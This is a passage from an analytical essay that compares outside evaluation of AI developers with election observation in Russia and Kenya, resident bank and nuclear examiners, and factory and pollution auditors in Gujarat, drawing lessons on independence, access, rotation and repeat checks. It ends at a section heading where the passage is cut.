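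None of the arrangements at Anthropic or OpenAI would satisfy this list. Anthropic can redact METR's reports, and OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may question. Some of the difference is reasonable, because a company has more legitimate secrets about how it trains models than a government has about how it counts votes. It is harder to see why a developer couldn't promise not to punish staff for what they tell an evaluator, especially after the October dismissals at OpenAI.

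The declaration also states that a decision to observe does not imply that the observers consider the election credible. An organisation should stay away if people are likely to interpret its presence "as giving legitimacy to a clearly undemocratic electoral process". Any mission that does observe under those conditions should say publicly that its presence does not imply legitimacy. A mission that covers only part of an election must also say that it draws no conclusion about the rest.

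This rule depends on how other people will interpret the observers' presence, so an organisation's good intentions don't excuse breaking it. But the rule is hard to apply, because the organisation has to decide that an election is clearly undemocratic before observing it, which may look like prejudice, and has to guess how the public will react.

### Refusing to observe in Russia

The OSCE's election office, known as ODIHR, has refused Russian invitations on a simpler ground. It asked whether its observers could do their work.

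In November 2007 ODIHR (2007) told Russia that delays and restrictions would prevent ODIHR from properly observing the coming parliamentary election. Another part of the OSCE observed the election anyway. Three months later ODIHR (2008) cancelled its mission to the presidential election. Russia did not invite observers to the March 2 vote until January 28, too late for them to see candidates being registered. ODIHR offered to accept a limited mission and listed its minimum conditions, but Russia would not meet them.

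ODIHR and the OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly sent no observers to Russia's 2021 parliamentary elections because Russia limited how many could come. According to ODIHR's *No OSCE observers for Russian parliamentary elections following major limitations* (2021), its experts had visited Russia and judged that 80 long-term and 420 short-term observers were necessary. Russia cited the pandemic and allowed 50, plus 10 from the Parliamentary Assembly. ODIHR replied that no current pandemic rule seemed to prevent a full mission.

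| Russian election | Terms for ODIHR | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2007, parliament | Late invitation, with new restrictions | ODIHR declined |
| 2008, president | Late invitation, with limits on the mission's composition and length | ODIHR cancelled |
| 2021, parliament | 50 observers, when ODIHR wanted 500 | ODIHR declined |
| 2024, president | No invitation | No mission |
| 2026, parliament | No invitation | No mission |

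ODIHR refused to observe Russia's 2021 election on the principle that observers decide how many of them are necessary, rather than on the ground that its presence would legitimise an undemocratic election. Either reason would have had much the same effect, because Russia could not cite a mission that never came. The principle was easier to defend, because anyone can compare the 50 observers Russia allowed with the 500 ODIHR wanted, whereas judging the election in advance would have started an argument about bias.

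Before they negotiate, AI evaluators could copy this by publishing the minimum time, staff and access they need. If SecureBio had published such a minimum, it could more easily have declined OpenAI's shortened assessment of Astra, and the public would have understood why.

Russia was not persuaded, and a senior diplomat complained of "all-or-nothing logic" at ODIHR, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. In a separate report, TASS (2021) quoted a senator saying that neither the presence nor the absence of ODIHR's observers could determine an election's legitimacy. Russia then stopped inviting them. ODIHR's *Russian Federation continues to violate international commitments in a worrying pattern* (2026) describes the 2026 parliamentary election as the third nationwide vote in a row that the OSCE could not observe. The war in Ukraine probably explains more of this than the refusal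 in 2021. In Hyde's terms, a government that no longer expects rewards from the West has less reason to invite observers as a signal.

### Praise before the count was over

In Kenya in 2017, a president's lawyer cited observers' praise in court to defend an election that the judges then annulled.

Kenyan President Uhuru Kenyatta ran for re-election against Raila Odinga on August 8. Polling stations had to transmit their results electronically to constituency and national centres, where officials would add them up. On August 10, while this was still going on, missions from the African Union, the European Union and the Carter Center published preliminary reports. The missions mentioned problems, including unreliable transmission. But according to Devex's *Kenyans urge re-examination of role of election observers*, they reported no signs of central or local manipulation and called on the losers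 to concede gracefully.

John Kerry, the former US secretary of state, who helped lead the Carter Center's mission, went further in person than its written report did. The Kenyan newspaper Nation's *Ruling brings into focus role of election observers* quotes him as saying that the election commission had done an "extraordinary job to ensure that Kenya has free, fair and credible polls" and reports that he told the opposition to "get over it and move on". Odinga complained that the observers had watched the voting and tallying but not the transmission of results.

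On August 11 the commission declared Kenyatta the winner with 8,203,290 votes, according to the Supreme Court of Kenya's judgment. Odinga challenged the result, and Kenyatta's lawyer, Fred Ngatia, cited the observers' endorsement in his defence. On September 1 the court annulled the election by four votes to two.

According to the Carter Center's summary (2017), the judges found that the commission had not given Odinga's side enough access to its computer servers to check how the results had arrived, although the constitution requires a transparent election. They also found that the violations were more than minor errors and raised serious doubts about whether the vote had freely expressed the people's will, regardless of who had won. Ndungu (2017), who dissented, remarked in the first paragraph of *Summarised Dissenting Opinion of Njoki Ndungu, SCJ* that many regional and international observers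 had hailed the election.

Two weeks later Kerry and Touré (2017), in *One Cheer for Democracy in Kenya*, defended the mission they had led. They wrote that the media had wrongly reported observers as declaring the election free and fair. Their report had covered only voting and counting, had noted the failures of electronic transmission, and had reserved judgement on the rest. They had expected paper forms, if officials used them properly, to let people check the results. *Re-evaluating international observation of Kenya's 2017 elections* (2019) largely agrees with them, and finds that the preliminary statements gave no final verdict and did not comment on the tallying, where the problems arose.

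This defends the written reports well but not Kerry's remarks, since nobody who heard him praise "free, fair and credible polls" would have guessed that he had no view yet on the result. Kenyatta's lawyer did not need to misquote a report because he could appeal to the favourable public mood. Similarly, METR's agreement with Anthropic was easier to repeat than METR's objections.

The observers also lacked full access. Marietje Schaake, who led the EU's mission, later said that Kenya had relied heavily on technology and that observers "did not have access to the backend of the system", The Elephant reports. They had seen most of what went well in the election. Her mission's final report identified problems with transmission, tallying and transparency, but the court had already ruled by then.

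Kerry and Touré had an honourable reason to sound reassuring in August. More than 1,000 people had died in violence after Kenya's 2007 election, and they wrote that the tension reminded them of it. USIP's *Violence Prevention through Election Observation* (2020) warns that critical statements after an election can worsen tensions and provoke violence, so missions need to consider their wording and timing carefully. METR faced a milder version of this problem when it wrote its report on OpenAI, because it worried about future invitations.

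Kerry and Touré's strongest point is that the foreign missions pressed everyone with complaints to take them to court, including Odinga, who had said he would not. The court then annulled the presidential election, which no observer had the power to do. In an Ipsos survey of Kenyans in mid-October, 59% still wanted foreign observers at future elections, according to Nation's *A look into pivotal role observers play in elections*.

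Local observers may have deserved more attention. In a statement that Freedom House quotes, a coalition of Kenyan civil society groups said that domestic observers had identified the problems central to the case and that foreign observers had dismissed these problems as negligible.

### Whether to go at all

Critics of observation think the risk of lending legitimacy is often too high. CSIS's *Biden's Diplomats Should Boycott Discredited African Elections* argues that a mission loses value when an election's outcome is "precooked". Carothers, in *The Observers Observed*, had earlier complained that observer missions often involve "as much show as substance", although he thought they had clearly improved many elections. The ACE Project, which publishes guidance on running elections, reports that some organisations will not send observers unless the election and the country meet a minimum standard.

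Observers reply that they have to be present to criticise. A government can dismiss a foreign critic who was never there, but it has more trouble dismissing a mission that it invited and that visited hundreds of polling stations. Condemnation by international observers helped set off mass protests in Georgia in 2003 and Ukraine in 2004. The people with the most to lose from a false endorsement often want observers anyway. Election Reformers Network's *The Kenyan Elections and the Future of Election Observing* points out that opposition leaders and civil society groups welcome them, as governments do.

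The results from Armenia and Ghana partly support this reply, because observers reduced suspicious votes or registrations at the places they visited, regardless of what they later reported. The reply is weaker when observers can't see the stage at which the government would cheat. A mission that sees only orderly polling stations will report favorably even if officials alter the totals elsewhere.

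Staying away also has a drawback, because a mission that refuses to go can't write a report. The Russian citizens' group Golos used to watch elections from inside the country, but it dissolved under pressure from the authorities. In 2026 Russian voters had no report on the election from either Golos or the OSCE.

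## Resident examiners in banks and nuclear plants

*Resident examiners* work permanently inside nuclear plants and large American banks, but they act for a public authority that can compel the firm to hand over records, correct a fault or stop operating. Russia could keep election observers out by not inviting them, but these firms can't keep their examiners out. They also don't choose the examiners, set their questions or redact their findings.

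Anthropic's comparison of its own scheme with bank supervision is therefore more accurate about where the evaluators work than about what powers they have. METR has one advantage over a bank examiner in that it can publish its findings. American bank examiners' ratings and reports are confidential, so the public usually learns what they found only after a bank has failed.

### What an examiner can do alone

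The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises America's national banks, including many of the largest. Its resident examiners have "unrestricted, real-time access" to a bank's information systems, according to OCC (2014), and can speak to its managers face to face.

They need the agency behind them for most other things. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, describe how the pressure on an American bank can increase:

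1. Examiners tell the bank's managers what they must improve.
2. The examination team rates the bank from 1 (best) to 5, based on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.
3. The agency takes informal action, in which the bank commits itself in writing to solving the problem.
4. The agency takes formal action. It can order the bank to stop a practice, remove senior managers or end the bank's deposit insurance.

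At the OCC, the most serious matters go to a committee of senior officials, where the bank's examiner-in-charge can give a view. OCC (2016) adds that whether other matters go to more senior staff depends on judgement and on the agency's culture.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divides authority similarly. Its resident inspectors can raise a hazard with a plant's managers at once, but only senior officials can order a reactor to shut down. An individual examiner therefore has no veto in either industry, and managers listen because of what the agency might do next.

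That power can also make examiners less candid. Some downgrades, such as from 2 to 3, automatically restrict what a bank may do. OCC staff told outside reviewers in 2013 that some examiners hesitated to downgrade a bank when they thought the restrictions were inappropriate. An evaluator at an AI company has less reason to hesitate, since its verdict has no automatic legal consequences.

### Deference at the New York Fed

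*Capture* is the drift of a monitor towards the interests or outlook of the body it monitors. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation that benefits them. Resident examiners may drift simply because they see the bank's staff every day, rely on them for explanations and hear their side of every question.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises several of the biggest Wall Street firms, asked David Beim of Columbia University to examine what had gone wrong. His 2009 report, as quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), recorded a belief among staff that supervisors had "paid excessive deference to banks" and so had been less aggressive in finding and following up on problems. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim says that senior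 Fed officers asked him to remove this remark but gave no argument for doing so, and that he refused.

Three weeks is hardly long enough for friendships or job offers to corrupt anyone, so the supervisor may have been describing a habit that newcomers learned from their colleagues. According to ProPublica's *Carmen Segarra's Secret Recordings from Inside New York Fed*, Beim also found that examiners feared contradicting their bosses, whose push for consensus too often watered down findings. Some of the deference was therefore towards the Fed's own managers, and moving examiners out of the banks would not have changed that. Beim relied on interviews, which can't show how many findings the Fed lost this way.

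Beim advised the New York Fed to hire expert examiners who were not afraid to speak up. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years of experience in compliance, seemed to fit that description. The Fed placed her at Goldman Sachs in November 2011 and fired her after seven months. She sued, claiming that the Fed had retaliated against her for refusing to back down from a negative finding about Goldman's handling of conflicts of interest. Fortune's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) reports that a judge dismissed the case without ruling on its merits, because the facts did not fit the statute she had sued under.

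Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of audio at work. On the recordings, according to This American Life's *The Secret Recordings of Carmen Segarra*, the Fed's top official inside Goldman calls one of the bank's deals "legal but shady", and a supervisor tells Segarra how an examiner should talk and act to succeed at the Fed. ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes* quotes Senator Sherrod Brown as saying that the recordings confirmed a suspicion that regulators were "too cozy toward the industry they are meant to police". The New York Fed rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and said it based personnel decisions only on job performance.

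The recordings are unusually direct evidence of how examiners talk among themselves. But journalists chose the excerpts, and a recording of a meeting can't establish why an employer dismissed someone months later. Outsiders have two incompatible accounts and no ruling on which is true, as with the three researchers OpenAI fired in 2026.

The Fed dismissed Segarra, and her independence from Goldman could not protect her from her own managers. An embedded evaluator could face the same difficulty. A junior member of METR's team with an awkward finding would have to persuade METR's leaders, who also have to keep METR's access to the company.

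### Moving examiners out of the banks

In 2013 the OCC invited current and former supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore, and a former International Monetary Fund official, to review its work. Large banks in those three countries had come through the crisis well. The reviewers advised the agency to move most resident examiners into its own offices and keep the resident programme on a "much smaller scale" (OCC, 2013).

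They were as concerned about examiners' knowledge as about their loyalty. Some examiners had worked in the same bank for many years and could become too friendly with its middle managers, which would make outsiders suspect capture. These examiners also no longer saw other banks to compare it with, so they might assume that its controls were adequate. Examiners in different banks talked to each other too little. The banks appreciated the close contact but wanted examiners to tell them more about how other banks managed their risks.

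This is an argument against the proposal in the AI contract talks to bar embedded evaluators from working at two developers at once. Under such a rule, evaluators couldn't compare one developer's practices with another's. METR can better judge whether Anthropic monitors its agents well if it has also seen how OpenAI monitors its own.

The OCC already replaced the examiner in charge of each large bank every five years, much as accounting firms rotate the partner who leads an audit. The reviewers wanted all examiners to rotate in stages, so that a core team would always know the bank. The OCC agreed to rotate its large-bank examiners every five years in cities with several large banks, and to keep fewer of them on site. At the time, only about 130 of its 580 large-bank examiners worked in shared OCC offices, according to American Banker's *OCC Plans to Rotate Resident Examiners at Large Banks*.

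When a similar team returned in 2016, most examiners assigned to individual large banks still worked in those banks. More staff worked from OCC offices than before, but largely because the agency had expanded a group of specialists who compare practices across banks. The new rotation policy excluded examiners covered by union bargaining. It also let people change tasks within one bank's team, which did little to broaden their experience of other banks. The reviewers still judged the OCC's supervision more effective than in 2013, so the specialists may have achieved part of what rotation was meant to.

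The 2013 reviewers also knew of no evidence that, above some minimum, supervision improves in proportion to the number of examiners. Among the G20 countries, the number dedicated to a large, complex institution ranged from fewer than ten to more than 100 at some American banks. Nobody knows what the minimum is for an AI company, so the review doesn't settle whether six METR employees are enough for Anthropic.

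### Two examiners for the same bank

Beim's interviews suggested deference but could not show how a tougher examiner would have rated the same banks. Comparing different banks wouldn't show this either, since a weak bank may choose a lenient regulator. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) avoided this problem by studying state-chartered banks that could not choose who examined them. Under a 1994 law, state and federal examiners alternated at these banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The schedule did not depend on the bank's health, so a consistent difference in ratings should come from the examiners.

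The 2013 version of the study gives the results for 1996 to 2010. If state and federal examiners were equally strict, each group would account for about half of the changes in each direction.

| Change in a bank's rating | Made by federal examiners | Made by state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Federal examiners were tougher on all six parts of the rating. The gap was widest for management, probably the part that leaves examiners the most discretion. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital when it was the federal examiners' turn.

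The tougher examiners' ratings seem to have been justified. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures. Banks with a one-standard-deviation larger gap between their federal and state ratings were 40% more likely to fall into severe distress later. Agarwal and colleagues caution that these findings don't prove that leniency caused the failures or distress.

Some banks apparently prepared for their federal examinations. Their expenses, profits and bad loans began to change in the two quarters before the examiners arrived. The effect was limited, and banks could prepare only because they knew roughly when the examiners were coming.

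The economists then tested three explanations for the states' leniency:

- **Concern for the local economy.** This had the largest effect. When unemployment in a state was one standard deviation higher, the gap between its examiners and the federal ones grew by about 50%.
- **Weak resources.** States that spent less of their budget on training, or had fewer experienced examiners, were more lenient.
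- **Corruption or capture.** States with more convictions of corrupt officials were no more lenient. Nor were states whose examiners often left for jobs in finance. These states were actually tougher, perhaps because private firms hire the best examiners.

The last result is less firm than the first. The economists took their data on examiners' careers from a networking website. Their January 2012 draft (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) had listed regulatory capture as a partial explanation. They also found that examiners tended to be more lenient where the state legislature had a say over their funding, which might reflect pressure from banks.

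Even so, a ban on taking jobs in the industry would probably have left most of the problem in place. A state examiner who wants to save local jobs can give a bank a rating it doesn't deserve without hoping to gain personally. METR's worry about future invitations was a similar motive.

The study can't show whether working inside a bank makes examiners more lenient, because it covers mostly small banks that examiners visited periodically. Its best lesson for AI is the value of a second examiner. If two evaluators took turns examining the same developer on a fixed schedule, outsiders could see whether one was consistently more lenient, and the developer could not keep only the one it preferred.

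### Findings without action at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, a day after customers withdrew about $42 billion. Seven weeks later Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of how the Fed had supervised the bank.

The San Francisco Fed's supervisors had seen many of the problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed. At the time of its failure, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. In November 2021 the supervisors sent it six findings about liquidity, meaning its ability to pay depositors who want their money back. In 2022 they started preparing an informal agreement that would commit the bank to improvements, but had not finished it when the bank failed. In three successive annual examinations they also noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed the risk of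 rising interest rates, but they issued no formal finding on this until November 2022.

The Fed already had the evidence in its files, so more access would not have helped much. Barr concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not made it fix the problems quickly enough. Staff told his reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Barr linked this pressure to a policy shift under his predecessor, Randal Quarles, who disputed the explanation.

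The OCC's reviewers had warned about a similar problem ten years earlier, at a different agency. The number of unmet formal demands for correction at large banks had risen steadily since 2005. They wrote that following up on a finding was at least as important as making it, and recommended tracking how long each finding stayed open.

Publicizing the examiners' findings could have put pressure on Silicon Valley Bank, but it could also have started the run earlier. The risk of a run is a serious reason to keep bank examinations confidential, though it doesn't apply to AI developers, which have no depositors.

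### Unannounced access at nuclear plants

The NRC began placing resident inspectors at nuclear plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Each operating plant now has at least two. The NRC can compel plants to act on what its inspectors find and, unlike bank regulators, it publishes most of its safety inspection reports, so the public can read the findings.

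A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70, requires the plant's operator to provide resident inspectors with rent-free office space. The operator must also give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have identified themselves and complied with the rules on security, radiation and personal safety. It must ensure that its employees and contractors do not tell others at the plant that an inspector has arrived or is present, unless the inspector asks them to.

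With this employee-like access, the inspector can walk into the control room at three in the morning and see how the night shift works when it isn't expecting anyone. The ban on announcements matters because the right to enter is less useful if a guard phones ahead.

Most of the evidence at an AI company is in files, so the nearest equivalent to an unannounced visit would be an account that lets the evaluator open incident logs and training records without asking. Each request reveals to the company what the evaluator suspects, and METR had to keep asking OpenAI for data on the Hugging Face attack. Apollo has to involve OpenAI when an unapproved employee approaches it, which is nearly the opposite of the NRC's rule.

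The NRC also tries to keep its inspectors from growing too close to the plant. They can normally stay at one site for no more than seven years. Inspectors, their spouses and their minor children may not own shares in the companies the agency regulates. Local ties are harder to regulate. A nuclear plant is often the biggest employer in a rural area, so an inspector's neighbours and children's teachers may depend on it. The NRC expects inspectors to avoid personal relationships with plant staff that would cast doubt on their objectivity, but it can't reasonably forbid them to live in the community.

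### What the inspectors saw at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing a nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel when they found a hole about the size of an American football. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracks in the nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining, less than half an inch thick, held back the reactor's high-pressure water. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant through the top of the vessel.

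The corrosion had developed over years, while resident inspectors worked at the plant with the right to go almost anywhere. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the NRC should have identified or prevented it. The inspectors had known that boric acid had collected on the vessel's lid and clogged air filters. They did not realise these could be signs of a serious problem, so they did not fully report them to colleagues who might have understood. The NRC also considered the operator, FirstEnergy, a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

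The inspectors had enough access to see the clues, but they needed to know more about how boric acid corrodes steel, or to have someone to ask. Their failure did not require capture, since a colleague with no friends at the plant could have missed the meaning of a clogged filter just as easily.

The best evidence of deference comes from the NRC's headquarters. In August 2001 the agency warned operators about cracked nozzles and wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy asked to delay its plant's inspection until a shutdown already planned for the following spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency compromised and let it run until February 16, 2002. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had done so largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman at the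 time, disputed this finding.

The NRC was also misled. FirstEnergy admitted in 2006 that its employees had knowingly deceived the agency about the condition of the lid, and it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. The deception explains part of the NRC's decision, but the agency already suspected a problem and chose not to use its veto. Rotating the resident inspectors would not have changed the decision, because the officials who agreed to wait did not work at the plant.

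### Matching safeguards to failures

Bank and nuclear regulators use several safeguards for resident examiners, and these don't all protect against the same thing.

| Safeguard | Effect on capture | Effect on missed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation between firms | Limits familiarity | Provides comparisons, but costs knowledge of the firm |
| Bans on shareholdings and close personal ties | Reduces obvious conflicts of interest | None |
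| Offices outside the firm | Limits familiarity and looks more independent | Makes it easier to consult colleagues, but harder to notice things by chance |
| Immediate, unannounced access | Little | Makes it harder to hide or tidy up evidence |
| Specialist training and experts on call | Little, though trained examiners rely less on the firm's explanations | Helps examiners recognise what they see |
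| A second examiner from another agency | Exposes consistent leniency | Gives another chance to notice a problem |

Rotation and bans on close ties mainly guard against capture, while unannounced access and expertise mainly keep examiners from missing evidence. Davis-Besse illustrates how little access achieves without expertise. A second examiner helps with both problems if the two don't have the same training and assumptions.

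Evaluators could adopt some of these safeguards without a developer's permission. METR could limit how long any of its six people stays at Anthropic and replace them one at a time so the team keeps its knowledge of the company. It could also have specialists outside the team answer questions, though Anthropic would have to agree before they saw anything confidential.

None of the safeguards in the table would have made the Fed act on what it knew about Silicon Valley Bank. That would have required deadlines and someone willing to enforce them. An evaluator without a veto can't impose a deadline on an AI developer, but it can keep a public list of its unresolved findings, with the date it first reported each one.

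## Auditors of factories

Unlike bank examiners, who work for an agency that the bank can't dismiss, factory auditors usually work for the factory or for a company that buys from it. A group of economists has measured how much this changes what the auditors report.

A clothing brand that buys from factories abroad often makes its suppliers accept a code of conduct on matters such as child labour, wages and fire exits. A commercial auditing firm then visits the factory, checks it against the code and reports to its client. The firm can't take the brand's business elsewhere or close the factory, which only the brand and the government, respectively, can do. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, report that thousands of multinational companies use such codes, including every American company in the Fortune 500. In the audits they studied, the buyer nearly always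 decided which factories the auditors would visit and whether it or the factory would pay.

### Gujarat's audit system

Environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat worked much the same way, except that a regulator also received the reports. The state's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because official inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. Every year, a plant likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor, who measured its pollution on about one day in each of three seasons. The report went to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which could fine the plant, close it or have its electricity cut off.

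The court had foreseen that auditors might favour their clients. An audit team needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. It could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and its firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. A firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

These safeguards achieved little. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800 at the time, but plants reported paying an average of about 24,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At such prices, some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The board trusted the reports so little that it reviewed them mostly as a formality, and industry went to court to abolish the audits partly because the board was ignoring them.

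### The experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system over two years. They studied all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Most were textile plants. By random choice, 240 plants kept the old system and 233 got a new one with four changes:

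1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. The plant paid nothing to the auditor, and the fee covered the cost of a proper audit with a little left over.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but nobody announced the visits.
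4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with an independent measurement of the same pollutant at the same place.

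The difference was clearest for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke from the plants' boilers. The table gives the share of readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Readings in this range make a plant look compliant but not suspiciously clean.

| System | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Repeat checks just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

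Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of plants as over the particulate limit, while the repeat checks found 59% over it. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the repeat readings did not. If the clustering had an innocent cause, such as plants cleaning up only as much as the law requires or officials setting the limit at a level most plants could just meet, it would have appeared in the repeat readings too.

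The repeat checks also found more very low readings than the auditors did. Some auditors had apparently written down a figure just under the limit without measuring anything, even at plants where a real measurement would have looked better. Part of the problem was therefore that auditors skipped the work, rather than that they favoured the client.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Auditors still reported far more particulate readings just under the limit than the colleges found, so they were not fully honest even under the new system.

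These results provide numbers for the formula for belief after a clean report. Under the old system, about 56% of readings truly complied. If auditors passed all of those, they must also have passed about 65% of the readings that broke the limit. Someone who learned that an auditor had passed a reading should then have raised their belief that it complied from 56% to only about 66%. Under the new system, auditors passed about 14% of the readings that broke the limit, which would raise the same person's belief to about 90%. These figures are rough, but the auditors used the same forms and limits in both systems.

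### The same auditors under two sets of rules

Many auditing firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, so the researchers could compare each firm's reports under the two systems. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system. Better auditors joining the new system can't explain this difference. Neither can a firm having more money to spend, because it would have had the extra money for all its clients.

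This result weakens the case for relying on the choice of trustworthy evaluators, because the same firms that fabricated readings for one plant measured more honestly at another in the same season. It also counts against a market in which AI developers choose their own auditors. But Gujarat's auditors sold a cheap, standard product, and few people outside the state had heard of them. METR would lose much more if someone caught it inventing a result. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in a market with only a few firms have a stronger reason to protect their reputations, but add that in recent American history this has not been enough to keep reports reliable without oversight.

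METR refuses payment, but this addresses only part of what the experiment changed, because the developer still chooses the evaluator and can decline to invite it back. The pooled funding that Anthropic favours in the long run would resemble the second change in Gujarat. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed anything like the first change, in which someone other than the developer would choose the evaluator.

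Repeat checks would be easier to copy. A second evaluator could rerun a random sample of the first one's tests, or of the developer's own. A single number near a threshold, such as the 1.97 that METR calculated for Anthropic, proves nothing. But if developers' figures often fell just below their own thresholds, repeating the measurements would be the way to find out why.

### What happened to the pollution

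About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had never submitted an audit. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

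The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, and the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. The board's enforcement record suggests that plants cleaned up mainly where an accurate report was likely to lead to a penalty. When its inspectors found a plant polluting at less than one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

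Gujarat's auditors had no veto, but their honest reporting still reduced pollution because the pollution board had a veto and sometimes used it. No regulator is prepared to cut off an AI developer's electricity, and the experiment provides no evidence on how well embarrassment or pressure from customers would substitute for the board's enforcement.

### Which of the reforms mattered

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as one package because they had too few plants to test each separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, the higher fee or repeat checks. An auditor with a safe fee and nobody checking might have kept inventing readings, so the experiment doesn't prove that auditors become honest once the client stops paying them.

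The researchers argue that random assignment, repeat checks and an adequate fee depend on one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with repeat checks. If nobody checks the auditor's work, the plant can pay the auditor on the side. If the fee is too low, even a randomly assigned auditor can't afford to do the work.

The evidence on the accuracy bonus, which began a year after the other changes, is separate and weaker. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started, while plants under the old system showed no such jump. The bonus probably made auditors more accurate, though something else could have changed at the start of that year. There were also tentative signs that auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old system after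 a surprise check at one of their clients.

The package cost about $1,300 per plant, and a tentative estimate puts the benefits at $7,300. On January 23, 2015, the board changed its rules in response to the study, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the research. Under the new rules, auditors were randomly assigned and someone double-checked their work. 3ie does not mention a central pool or a bonus. If plants went on paying their auditors directly, the board adopted only part of what the researchers had tested, and their own argument is a reason to expect a smaller effect.

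India has since introduced national rules, which took effect on August 29, 2025, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) explains that these rules also assign auditors at random. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

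### Who does the audit

Short and colleagues looked for smaller influences in a much larger set of audits. One of the world's biggest social auditing companies gave them the results of 16,795 visits to 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They counted the violations auditors recorded on matters such as child labour, working hours and safety, and compared audits of the same factory by different teams. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

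| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, rather than the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The best-trained member had taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| The team was all women rather than all men | 0.35 more |
| The team was mixed rather than all men | Nearly 0.5 more |
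| Nobody had announced the visit | 0.2 more, possibly by chance |

Teams with longer experience at the company also recorded more violations, though each extra year added less than the one before. Graduate degrees made no clear difference, so training in the work itself seems to matter more than general education. The results on women may be partly explained by the fact that factory workers are often women and managers often men. Auditors said in interviews that female workers spoke more openly to other women. Evaluators at an AI company who rely on what employees will admit might also get different answers depending on who asks.

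Nobody repeated these audits, so a higher count may not be more accurate. A nervous or pedantic auditor could also record more. Nobody randomly assigned who would pay, either, although the researchers' interviews gave no sign that buyers made worse or better factories pay for their own audits. The finding on payment is more convincing because the experiment in Gujarat had a result in the same direction.

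Returning auditors report only about 4% fewer violations, but this supports the case for rotation that reviewers made about bank examiners. Short and colleagues suggest that an auditor who knows a factory tends to check the same things again, and may come to see things as its managers do. Some managers of auditing firms liked sending the same people back because they already knew the site and could finish sooner. However, rotation does not fix the problems caused by a bad contract. Auditors in Gujarat were making up readings even though a three-year limit was already in place.

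### Certified three weeks before a fire

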